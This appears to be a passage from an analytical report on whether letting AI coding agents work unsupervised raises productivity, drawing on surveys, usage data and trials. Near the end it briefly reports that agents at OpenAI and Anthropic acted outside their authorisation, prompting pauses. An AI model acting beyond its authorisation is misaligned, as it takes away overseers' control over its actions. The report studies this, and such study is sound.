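Concurrency is a plausible source of an autonomy premium because a person can run more agents at once if she doesn't have to watch each one. Suppose a task takes a developer an hour by hand. With an agent, she spends ten minutes briefing it, it works for 30 minutes, and she spends ten minutes reviewing the result. If she has to watch it work, each task takes 50 minutes of her time, however many agents she has. If she can leave it alone, each task takes 20 minutes of her time, and she can finish three an hour by briefing and reviewing other agents while it works. She needs only 2.5 agents on average, because each task lasts 50 minutes and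 needs her for 20 of them. More agents would not increase her output because her time is already fully used.

A trial that gives developers one task at a time and measures how long each takes would record 50 minutes for both ways of working, and so would find a 17% saving over working by hand but no autonomy premium. METR acknowledges that its trials may have underestimated AI's potential in this way, though developers in the first trial had little waiting time to fill. METR suggests letting participants work on several tasks at once, or giving them larger tasks that they can divide among agents.

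The correlation does not prove that concurrency caused the savings. Employee A used Claude Code for over 11 hours a day on 26 days of the month, so he differed from his colleagues in much more than the number of agents he ran. Work that divides into separate, well-defined pieces is easier to run in parallel and easier for an agent to do well, which would produce the same pattern. The extra tasks may also be worth less. In his most extreme session, with an estimated 196-fold time saving, Employee A sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated that the job would take 13 hours by hand, but Employee A might never have compared so many tools himself.

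Concurrency also doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Employee A ran 2.2 times as many agents as Employee G, but his estimated saving was 5.5 times as large. Longer unattended runs could explain some of the rest, since they reduce the time a person spends typing even with only one agent running.

Most people rarely run agents in parallel. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed a month of Claude Code activity and found that 84% of users never ran more than two agents at once. Several agents were running during only 6.1% of active time. Even users who sometimes ran four or more ran only one most of the time. These figures exclude sub-agents, which Claude Code can start by itself within a session.

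In the same data, the large apparent benefit of running several agents is based largely on comparing regular users with people who had barely tried the tool. People who had run at least four agents at once made a median of 2.3 commits an hour and were active for a median of 32.5 hours that month. For those who had run only one at a time, the medians were zero commits an hour and 0.7 hours.

An agent can also divide one task among sub-agents that work in parallel, but the benefits are uncertain. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compared 2,124 runs of three coding agents, with and without sub-agents. Sub-agents increased the amount of text the models processed, and therefore the cost, but their effect on success varied between tools and tasks. Some runs failed because the agents coordinated badly or could not combine their changes.

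### More than a day's work in a day

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, applied METR's idea to finished code. It studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. Three language models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and divided it among the days on which the contributor had made commits for that pull request. It then counted the days with more than 24 hours' worth of work:

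| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with at least 24 hours' work |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 8.2% |

The starting figure of 2.0% represents only two days, so the later quarters of 2025 are a better baseline. The share rose at least about eightfold from those quarters. The rise is more reliable than the level, because the highest of the three models' estimates was typically 2.5 times the lowest. A contributor who worked on something for a week but committed it all on one day would also appear to have done a week's work that day.

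Epoch regards the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently. The method also cannot show whether a contributor supervised one agent closely, left several agents running or used no AI.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

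Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the extra code implies for a researcher's total output. His simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that

research output = √(code × other work).

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

Kwa found that this figure hardly depends on how easily code can replace other research work. If code is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers would spend less of their time coding as it became faster. To have produced eight times as much code, they would have needed AI to make them 23 times as fast at coding, and the time freed for other work would bring the total gain to 2.75. If the elasticity is 2, they would spend most of their time coding, so a speed-up of 4.8 times would be enough, and the total gain would be 2.91.

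The model works poorly at much lower elasticities. Kwa considers the result at 0.3 implausible, because AI would have to make coding more than 100 times as fast and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Yet Demirer and colleagues fitted an elasticity of 0.25 to their results for autocomplete. The two models differ, so the values need not match, but they may conflict because much of the extra code at Anthropic adds little value.

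Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. He acknowledges that AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. Developers in METR's first trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI, though with a wide margin of error. Adjusting for this lowers his estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1 times.

Nate Rush, who worked on that trial, says in a comment in Kwa's note that a doubling is plausible but that Kwa concludes too much from one measure. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than to eight. Researchers would then produce about 1.6 times as much by Kwa's simplest formula. Rush also questions which employees the average includes.

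The timing of the increase suggests that autonomy may have contributed to it. Anthropic says output began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. According to Kwa, code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and eight times by the second quarter of 2026. By his formula, that rise would mean a further 79% gain in research output within six months. But the models also became more capable over those months, which would have helped even engineers who supervised every step. Anthropic has not published separate figures for supervised and unsupervised work.

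## What company surveys say about deployment and returns

In surveys, companies' deployment of agents has so far grown faster than their profit. If agents let people do much more useful work, the companies that deploy them should eventually earn more. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, which the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at about 22%.

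Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, down from 39% in McKinsey's previous survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025).

McKinsey defined agents as systems that "act in the real world" and can autonomously plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. An interactive agent such as Claude Code fits that definition even when a developer watches every step, so the 40% does not measure unsupervised use. A company that scales agents in one function may also not use them in most others. No more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, although 31% of those at technology companies did so in software engineering.

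Of the 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own work, 72% were senior managers or executives. They know what their company spends, but may not know how closely their staff supervise an agent. Their answers about profit are also judgements, because company accounts don't record earnings from AI separately.

The flat profit figure is weaker evidence against agents than it looks, because the 40% covers only large companies and the 37% covers companies of all sizes. With the 2026 mix of large and small companies, the share scaling agents rose from about 24% to 29%. If 39% of those extra companies already reported a profit effect from other AI, agents could have raised the overall share reporting one by at most 3 percentage points. Chance alone could produce a change of that size between surveys of about 1,500 and 1,750 AI-using respondents. A yes-or-no question also misses growth at companies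 that already answered yes, such as a rise from 1% of profit to 3%.

### How many firms use AI at all

The US Census Bureau surveys a much broader range of firms, most of them small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 responses collected between November 2025 and early 2026, with a response rate of around 10%. About 18% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. Firms expected the unweighted share to reach 22% within six months, or by about July 2026.

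That expectation was plausible. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms had planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption by the end of June was in line with those plans. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports adoption of 17% to 20% from December to May. A chart in Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* (2026), which runs to August, shows that roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest use AI.

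Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with these because the Census Bureau used to ask about using AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about using it in any business function, which includes drafting emails.

The main Census question does not separate agents from assistants. A firm where one person asked a chatbot for a slogan counts the same as a firm whose agents process every invoice. Additional questions came a little closer by asking what AI had done to workers' tasks. Among firms using AI, 66% said it helped people with their tasks but neither replaced tasks nor created new ones. Of those that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. These answers still don't identify which firms use agents, because an agent may help with a task without replacing it, and ordinary automation may also replace tasks.

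### What executives say about productivity

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

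The productivity measure was sales volume per employee, according to NDTV's *Over 90% Of Companies Admit AI Has Done Nothing For Employment*. An accountant who finishes a report in half the time raises this measure only if the firm then sells more or employs fewer people.

A second survey, by researchers at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and their colleagues, had more favourable results. The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) reports on the main wave, in which 603 members of a panel of financial executives responded in November and December 2025. On average, they reported gains in labour productivity. The full study, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), covers 734 executives and describes adoption as "widespread but shallow", consisting mostly of subscriptions.

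The two results can both be right. If nine firms in ten gain nothing and the tenth gains 10%, the average gain is 1%. Baslandze and colleagues also found that executives perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure. They think this is probably because extra revenue takes time to arrive. Developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed, so executives may also be perceiving some gains that don't exist.

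### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their "agentic AI" projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. This was a forecast about decisions that companies had mostly not yet made, though people often repeat it as a finding about failure. Gartner's announcement cites a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, according to Outsourcing Today's *Gartner predicts over 40% of Agentic AI projects will be canceled*. Such a poll can describe the attendees' plans and experience at the time, but it can't establish how many projects companies will cancel by the end of 2027.

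Many of the projects may not have involved agents at all, in which case cancelling them is not evidence about the value of autonomy. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reports Gartner's estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones. Gartner accused others of "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots and assistants as agents.

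The forecast can't be checked until the end of 2027. It is consistent with McKinsey's finding that more large companies are scaling agents, since a company could start ten projects, drop four and expand six. A 40% cancellation rate would not necessarily be bad, because trying ten inexpensive projects to find six good ones can be a sensible way to learn. The rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often companies cancel other software projects.

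Gartner's explanation for its forecast is now more dated than the forecast figure. Its analyst Anushree Verma said that current models were too immature to pursue complex business goals on their own, and that many supposed uses of agents did not need one, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled*. The first point concerned the models of early 2025, and METR's measured time horizons have since grown from about an hour to at least 16 hours, although mostly on software tasks. The second point still applies, because improving an agent adds nothing where an assistant would do.

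### The MIT report and its 95%

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. They belong to NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops infrastructure for networks of agents. Between January and June 2025 they reviewed over 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

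The 95% comes from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

| Share of organisations | General chatbots and assistants | Tools built for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 95% figure counts every organisation outside the bottom right cell, including the 40% that never investigated a task-specific tool and another 40% that investigated one but didn't pilot it. A quarter of the organisations that piloted one succeeded, compared with about four in five for general chatbots.

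"Zero return" is also a much stronger claim than the chart supports. Challapally and colleagues counted a task-specific tool as successful only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool with a modest benefit would count as a failure. Elsewhere they define success as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and say they measured returns six months after the pilot. They acknowledge that six months may be too short, that definitions of success varied between organisations, and that the figures come from interviews rather than company accounts. If the chart covers the 52 organisations they interviewed, the 5% represents two or three of them.

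*MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), a Fortune article, reported in its headline that 95% of pilots were failing. Investors took the MIT report as an indictment of AI as a whole. A few days later, Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) pointed out that this was not quite what the report had said. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) called the report confusing and its headline clickbait, and complained that a copy was hard to obtain. Its harshest criticism was that the report's conclusions went too far beyond its data, and the chart supports that criticism.

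Later surveys do not support a 95% failure rate for AI in general. In both 2025 and 2026, well over a third of McKinsey's respondents reported some profit from it. McKinsey classes 6% of respondents as "high performers", meaning that they attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its value significant. This figure and NANDA's 5% measure different things, and their similarity is probably a coincidence.

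The report is an odd source for arguments against agents, because Challapally and colleagues blame the failures on tools that cannot remember or learn from feedback, and recommend agents as the remedy. They have an interest in that conclusion, and they did not compare agents with assistants. One of their interviews is evidence against it. A lawyer whose firm had bought a $50,000 contract-analysis tool kept using ChatGPT for drafting, because she could guide it and revise until she got what she wanted.

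### Lag, leakage or weak tools

Suppose a company has an operating profit of $100 million and pays its software engineers $20 million. Agents costing $1 million save 20% of the engineers' time, worth $4 million. If the company cuts its payroll by $4 million, profit rises by 3%, which is below McKinsey's threshold for a high performer. If it keeps the engineers and has them build more features, profit first falls by 1%. Profit recovers if customers pay more for the new features, but it may never recover if competitors add similar ones at the same time.

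The first two explanations are hard to tell apart because early results would look the same whether the gain was delayed or permanently lost. Fortune recalls a precedent for a delay in economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Firms had to learn how to use computers well, and Demirer expects they will have to do the same with coding agents. Nearly three quarters of McKinsey's high performers had fundamentally redesigned some of their workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. But the redesign may not explain their performance, since well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money.

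Executives' confidence about the future is poor evidence for a lag. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. A better test would compare companies that scaled agents early with similar companies that scaled them later. If the lag is real, the early group's profits should rise first. The 552 respondents who answered McKinsey's survey in both years could be a starting point for this comparison, but probably too few of them changed their use of agents between the surveys.

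There is more direct evidence that gains shrink before they reach profit. Saved time lowers a company's costs only if it pays for fewer hours of work, and in the Census data only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. Eighty percent of McKinsey's respondents said AI made them personally more productive, about twice the share who saw any effect on profit. Demirer and colleagues found that gains also shrink between writing code and releasing software. Rising AI bills can offset part of the remaining gains, and a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Nearly a third said their organisation had built some software with coding agents instead of buying it, which saves money only if building and maintaining the software costs less than buying it.

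Weak tools probably explain more of the disappointment in 2025 than in 2026. Models improved a great deal between McKinsey's two surveys, but profit effects did not become more common, so model quality was probably not the only obstacle. Weak tools may still be the explanation where the evidence of benefit is a worker's own impression. Many companies have also hardly tested what their tools can do, if their overall use resembles that of executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week.

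For now, leakage best explains the flat profits because it follows from the rarity of job cuts, which the surveys do record. Some of what looks like leakage may turn out to be a lag.

### What a useful question would ask

None of these surveys isolates the autonomy premium. They ask about profit or productivity from AI as a whole, and companies that use agents usually have assistants too. McKinsey's high performers illustrate the problem:

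| Share of respondents whose organisation is scaling the tool | High performers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 77% | 45% |
| Software coding agents | 40% | 20% |
| Other agents | 40% | 15% |

Tinkoff and colleagues stress that high performers are 2.7 times as likely as other companies to be scaling non-coding agents. In percentage points, however, the gap between the two groups is widest for chatbots. High performers use more AI of every kind and spend more on it, and the sample includes only 92 of them.

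A useful survey question would compare two ways of using AI for the same process. A company that processes invoices, for example, could report the staff time needed per correctly processed invoice when an agent works alone, including time spent briefing it, checking its work and repairing mistakes. It would report the same figure for similar invoices that staff process with the best available assistant, and the cost of the AI in each case. The survey could ask whether anyone intervened before the AI delivered its result, instead of relying on the word "agent".

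Managers could not answer this from memory, so the company would have to keep records. It would also have to prevent staff from giving the agent only the easy invoices, perhaps by assigning invoices at random for a month. If the agent needed 3 minutes of staff time per correct invoice and the assistant needed 5, the premium would be 2 minutes per invoice, minus any extra cost of the agent. The effect on profit would depend on how the company used the saved time.

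## How much autonomy users choose and pay for

Usage records show how closely people supervise their agents, which company surveys rarely cover. People who let an agent work alone presumably expect to gain from it, so their behaviour is evidence of demand for autonomy. It is weaker evidence that autonomy raises productivity, because people can misjudge how much their tools help, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or want something other than more output.

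### Traces of agents on GitHub

Coding agents often leave traces in a project, such as an instruction file or a commit that names the agent as co-author. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for such traces in 128,018 active projects, each with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. On 21 February 2026, 12.1% of the projects had agent files or a setting that kept such files out of the public copy. Another 10.1% had only commits or pull requests that carried an agent's name, bringing the total to 22.2%.

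Developers can switch off these labels or commit an agent's work under their own names, so the true share is probably higher. Only 61% of projects with agent files or the setting also had labelled commits. If the same proportion of agent-using projects elsewhere have labelled commits, the 12,951 projects found through labels alone represent about 21,200 (12,951 ÷ 0.61), and the total share rises to 28.7%. The researchers call this a very rough approximation.

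Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, repeated the count in April and added projects created after 29 August 2025. Together with an earlier estimate by Robbes and colleagues, this gives:

| Date of count | Projects | Share with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Older projects | 15–20% |
| February 2026 | Older projects | 22–29% |
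| April 2026 | Older projects | 26–33% |
| April 2026 | New projects | 72–76% |

The figure for new projects probably overstates how common agents are among people starting a project. A new project entered the sample only if it reached 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months, which is easier with an agent. If 300 of 1,000 new projects used an agent, and half of those reached the threshold compared with a tenth of the rest, the sample would contain 150 projects with an agent and 70 without. The share using agents would then appear to be 68% instead of 30%. Many of the new projects in the sample were also tools for coding agents, and people who build such tools are unusually likely to use an agent.

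A single file or commit is enough to count as adoption. In April, 41% of the new projects with agent files, and 21% of the older ones, had detectable agent involvement in more than a fifth of their commits. Larger projects were more likely to show a trace of agent use, perhaps because they have more contributors who might leave one. But *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,240 projects that had published their AI chat logs, found the heaviest use in smaller, less mature projects with less collaboration.

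Other counts also rose quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites surveys by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Amplifying (2026), which publishes an index of coding agents, attributed 136.1 million commits and pull requests to agents as of 24 August and 225.8 million, from 22 agents, by 30 November. Better labelling can inflate growth in commit counts. According to Amplifying, Cursor labelled almost none of its commits before February 2026 but labelled 428,000 in one week that August.

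None of these counts measures autonomy. An agent can leave the same record whether the developer approved each of its actions or came back to a finished pull request. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reports that agents open nearly half of pull requests at the companies that use AI most. That figure includes any pull request in which an agent account made a commit, even if a developer steered the agent throughout.

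### How long agents work between messages

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring supervision. It reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median run lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February, or because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

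Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is that the longest runs grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out. Another is METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, although Anthropic acknowledges that this is not directly comparable with running times. Even if Anthropic is right, users may have good reason to keep runs short, because checking an hour's work can take longer than steering it along the way.

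By default, Claude Code asks permission for each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A typical session has about four turns, so if interruptions were independent, newer users would interrupt at least once in 19% of sessions and experienced users in 31%.

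Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the figures don't track the same people over time. Most people who disliked the tool had stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions, so part of the change may reflect who kept using it.

Users have to turn on automatic approval themselves, so their choice is better evidence of demand for autonomy than a default setting would be. But they may only want fewer prompts, because approving dozens of harmless commands is tedious. A developer can approve everything automatically and still watch the screen.

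These data probably understate autonomy because they exclude non-interactive runs, which a script starts with nobody present. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) says such use makes up a substantial share of activity. The February study also sampled nearly a million actions from other companies' products built on Claude. Claude judged that a person was involved in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic treats such figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

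### Cursor's heaviest users

Cursor publishes data on how developers use its product, which it has an interest in promoting. On 29 June 2026, 81% of its "power users" used subagents, compared with 15% of users in the middle band. In the most active group, 87% had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25% of users between the median and the top tenth.

Cursor ranks users by how much text its models process for them, and suggests that the heaviest users may show how others will work later. Subagents process a lot of text, so using them helps make someone a power user. Comparing power users with everyone else therefore exaggerates how much more common autonomy is among people who are deeply engaged in other ways. The top tenth of users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the text processed, so the product's totals come mostly from a small minority.

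Cursor's data on cloud agents, which work on a remote machine, suggest that people still get more from an agent by staying involved. In June 2026, about a third of single-turn conversations led to a pull request, and developers merged 67% of those, so about 22% of single-turn conversations produced a merged change. Of conversations with 12 or more turns, over four in five led to a pull request, and developers merged 59% of those, so at least 47% produced a merged change.

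The extra turns may not have caused the difference, since some people who sent only one message were probably just asking a question, and others gave up on a hopeless attempt. At these rates, short conversations took fewer messages per merged pull request, about 4.5 when people sent one message per conversation and roughly 25 when they sent 12. Someone with many small, separate tasks might do best to send one message for each and discard the failures, if failures are quick to recognise.

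Developers also seem to be checking less inside the editor. Cursor's figures, cited in Hyrax (2026), show that the share of agent-written changes reaching a commit without a separate manual step to accept them rose from 7% on 1 January 2026 to 36.3% on 16 May. A developer who skips that step can still read the whole change later, or a colleague can review the pull request, so the figures don't establish that developers no longer personally check the code, as Gergely describes it in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. In a sample of 268 merged agent pull requests from significant projects, Amplifying found that 44% had a human reviewer. Nearly all the pull requests by Cursor's and Copilot's agents had one, while people who used Codex or Devin mostly merged the work themselves.

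### Professionals who keep control

Studies suggest that experienced developers are more cautious. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 professionals work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. All had at least three years' experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which people trust the AI's code without reading it carefully.

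All 13 participants kept some control over what the agent built. Nine of them, working in their own field, carefully reviewed every change. Three who were doing unfamiliar work let the agent lead and did not always read its code, but they watched its decisions and tested the results. Two of them rejected extra software that the agent tried to install. Another participant gave the agent a long plan and told it to carry out only the first step. Developers in the survey said they had to change the agent's code about half the time on average.

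The developers delegated straightforward tasks that they could describe well, and found agents unsuitable for complex ones. A result by Kumar and colleagues, described by Robbes and colleagues, may explain this. Developers who gave Cursor's agent a whole task succeeded less often than those who split it into parts. The finding dates from early 2025, and better models have probably since increased the size of the tasks people can safely delegate.

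Willingness to delegate also depends on the person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between the activities they delegated. It cites a survey by Choudhuri and colleagues of 448 Microsoft developers, who would accept less autonomy where they were responsible for the outcome and more on demanding tasks. Developers with more AI experience and more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy.

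Developers who read code closely can still be lax about what an agent does. Among those in the 2026 survey who checked all or most of the agent's code with care, 61% often approved some kind of action after little more than a glance. Actions such as deleting data or reading a password file can do harm that never appears in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions this way more often than those who did not, possibly because heavy users are more likely both to hear of such problems and to tire of approval prompts.

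The observational studies and the usage data are fairly consistent. Professionals seem to give up control of individual steps sooner than control of the design or the final result. Huang and colleagues recruited their survey respondents from people active in AI projects on GitHub, who were probably more favourable to agents than most developers. The respondents' insistence on control is therefore unlikely to come from a general dislike of AI.

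### Other reasons to use an agent

People may use autonomous agents more for reasons that have little to do with productivity, such as default settings. Cursor made its agent the default mode in February 2025, and a change to its interface could increase the number of edits that take effect without users separately accepting them, even if their attitudes stayed the same.

Some developers adopt AI because their employers require it, including the 13 whom Huang and colleagues observed. Some companies also rank employees by AI use. Cursor's top 1% of users generate about 45 times as much code as the median user, and Gergely wonders whether they are partly trying to climb such rankings.

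Low prices have a similar effect. When an employer pays, or a subscription has a fixed fee, an extra run costs the developer nothing, so she may start one that is unlikely to be useful. If a seller is pricing below cost to win customers, use could fall when prices rise. At the software firm that paid for AI without limits, spending on Claude Code grew much faster than the number of merged pull requests.

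The novelty of using agents fades. In Huang's study, 36 of the 99 survey respondents said they started using agents out of curiosity after hearing about them from colleagues or influencers. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, the extra commits from autonomous agents fell by more than half within 30 weeks of adoption. People who still use agents after several months probably have a better reason than curiosity, though it may be habit or a company rule.

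People may also prefer agents because they make the work easier or more pleasant, even when they save no time. Huang's respondents rated their enjoyment of working with agents 5.1 out of 6 on average. One respondent, on disability benefits after more than 25 years in the profession, said agents had made it possible to program again.

Some people use agents for work they could not otherwise do. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* followed 5,346 developers who adopted Claude Code. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 a month before. Some may have installed Claude Code because they had already decided to start a project in a new language, so the agent may not have caused the whole increase. Measuring the time saved on a fixed task would still leave out the value of being able to attempt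 such a project.

Some participants in METR's second trial refused to work without AI, and people in its survey said they would give up a share of their salary to keep it. Both findings reflect all of these motives, and both are evidence of demand for AI in general. People who adopted autonomous agents also greatly increased their use of interactive ones, so even the keenest users do not seem to see autonomy as a replacement for directing the AI themselves.

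### What people pay for

AI companies' revenue is weak evidence of demand for autonomy because the same subscription often covers both chat and agents. If a subscription costs $20 a month, a customer who values chat at $30 and never uses the agent pays the same as one who values chat at $5 and unattended agents at $30. The 4.7 million paid GitHub Copilot seats reported in Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* are weak evidence for the same reason.

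Usage-based pricing distinguishes between customers better, but the bill still depends on much besides autonomy. An agent that tries five wrong approaches costs more than one that succeeds immediately. The choice of model matters even more. On Cursor's own test, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 37.5% at an average cost of $0.31 per task, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 56.5% at $10.51. A company that switched from Haiku to Fable could see its bill grow more than thirtyfold without giving the AI any more autonomy.

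According to Amplifying, Cursor was earning about $4 billion a year, and the bulk of it came from use that developers directed in the editor, although its background agents were opening 119,000 pull requests a week. This rough split suggests that people still spent more on AI they directed. Background agents could still be a large business, since they would bring in $800 million a year if "the bulk" meant 80%. The editor's share also includes interactive agents, so it does not measure spending on suggestions alone.

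Perplexity charges for its agent but not for Search, though the two products differ in much more than supervision. To isolate the value of working unsupervised, a company could offer the same model with and without supervision and randomly vary the price of unsupervised runs. If many customers kept paying at higher prices, that would show how much they valued not having to supervise the model.

### Three kinds of demand

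Demand for autonomy could mean that people want an agent to finish a bounded task unattended, to work for many hours without supervision, or to decide for itself what is worth doing. The evidence of demand is much stronger for the first than for the other two.

Cursor's background agents take on such tasks, and developers keep using them. According to Amplifying, developers merged 64.6% of the 467,652 pull requests that these agents opened over eight weeks in the summer of 2026. This rate is close to Cursor's own figures, so the company does not seem to have exaggerated it.

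There is some evidence that a small group of users wants long unsupervised work. Only one run in a thousand in Claude Code's interactive sessions lasted longer than about 45 minutes, and the heaviest users of Cursor are far more likely than others to run agents in parallel. Anthropic's data exclude scripted runs, which could include much more long unsupervised work. Low use may also reflect what agents can do reliably rather than what people want. In the 2026 survey of 203 developers, more than half of the answers about what would persuade them to grant more autonomy were about clear limits on agents, visible actions or changes that are easy to undo. Measures of output also omit problems with long unsupervised work. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some tool-using work after agents acted outside their authorisation.

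The data show little demand for agents that can set their own goals. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a model to list the decisions in each session and identify who made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Even when Claude made most of the planning decisions, it averaged only about 16 actions per message, compared with about eight when the user controlled how the work was done.

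The 30% of planning decisions that people left to Claude also includes choices of method, such as how to approach a goal the user had set, so it does not measure how often people let the agent choose the goal. Anthropic's earlier sample included a few assignments that were more open-ended, such as trading cryptocurrencies for profit, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. A person had still chosen the aim of making money. Coding tools provide poor evidence of demand for agents that choose their own goals, because a developer normally starts by telling the agent what she wants.
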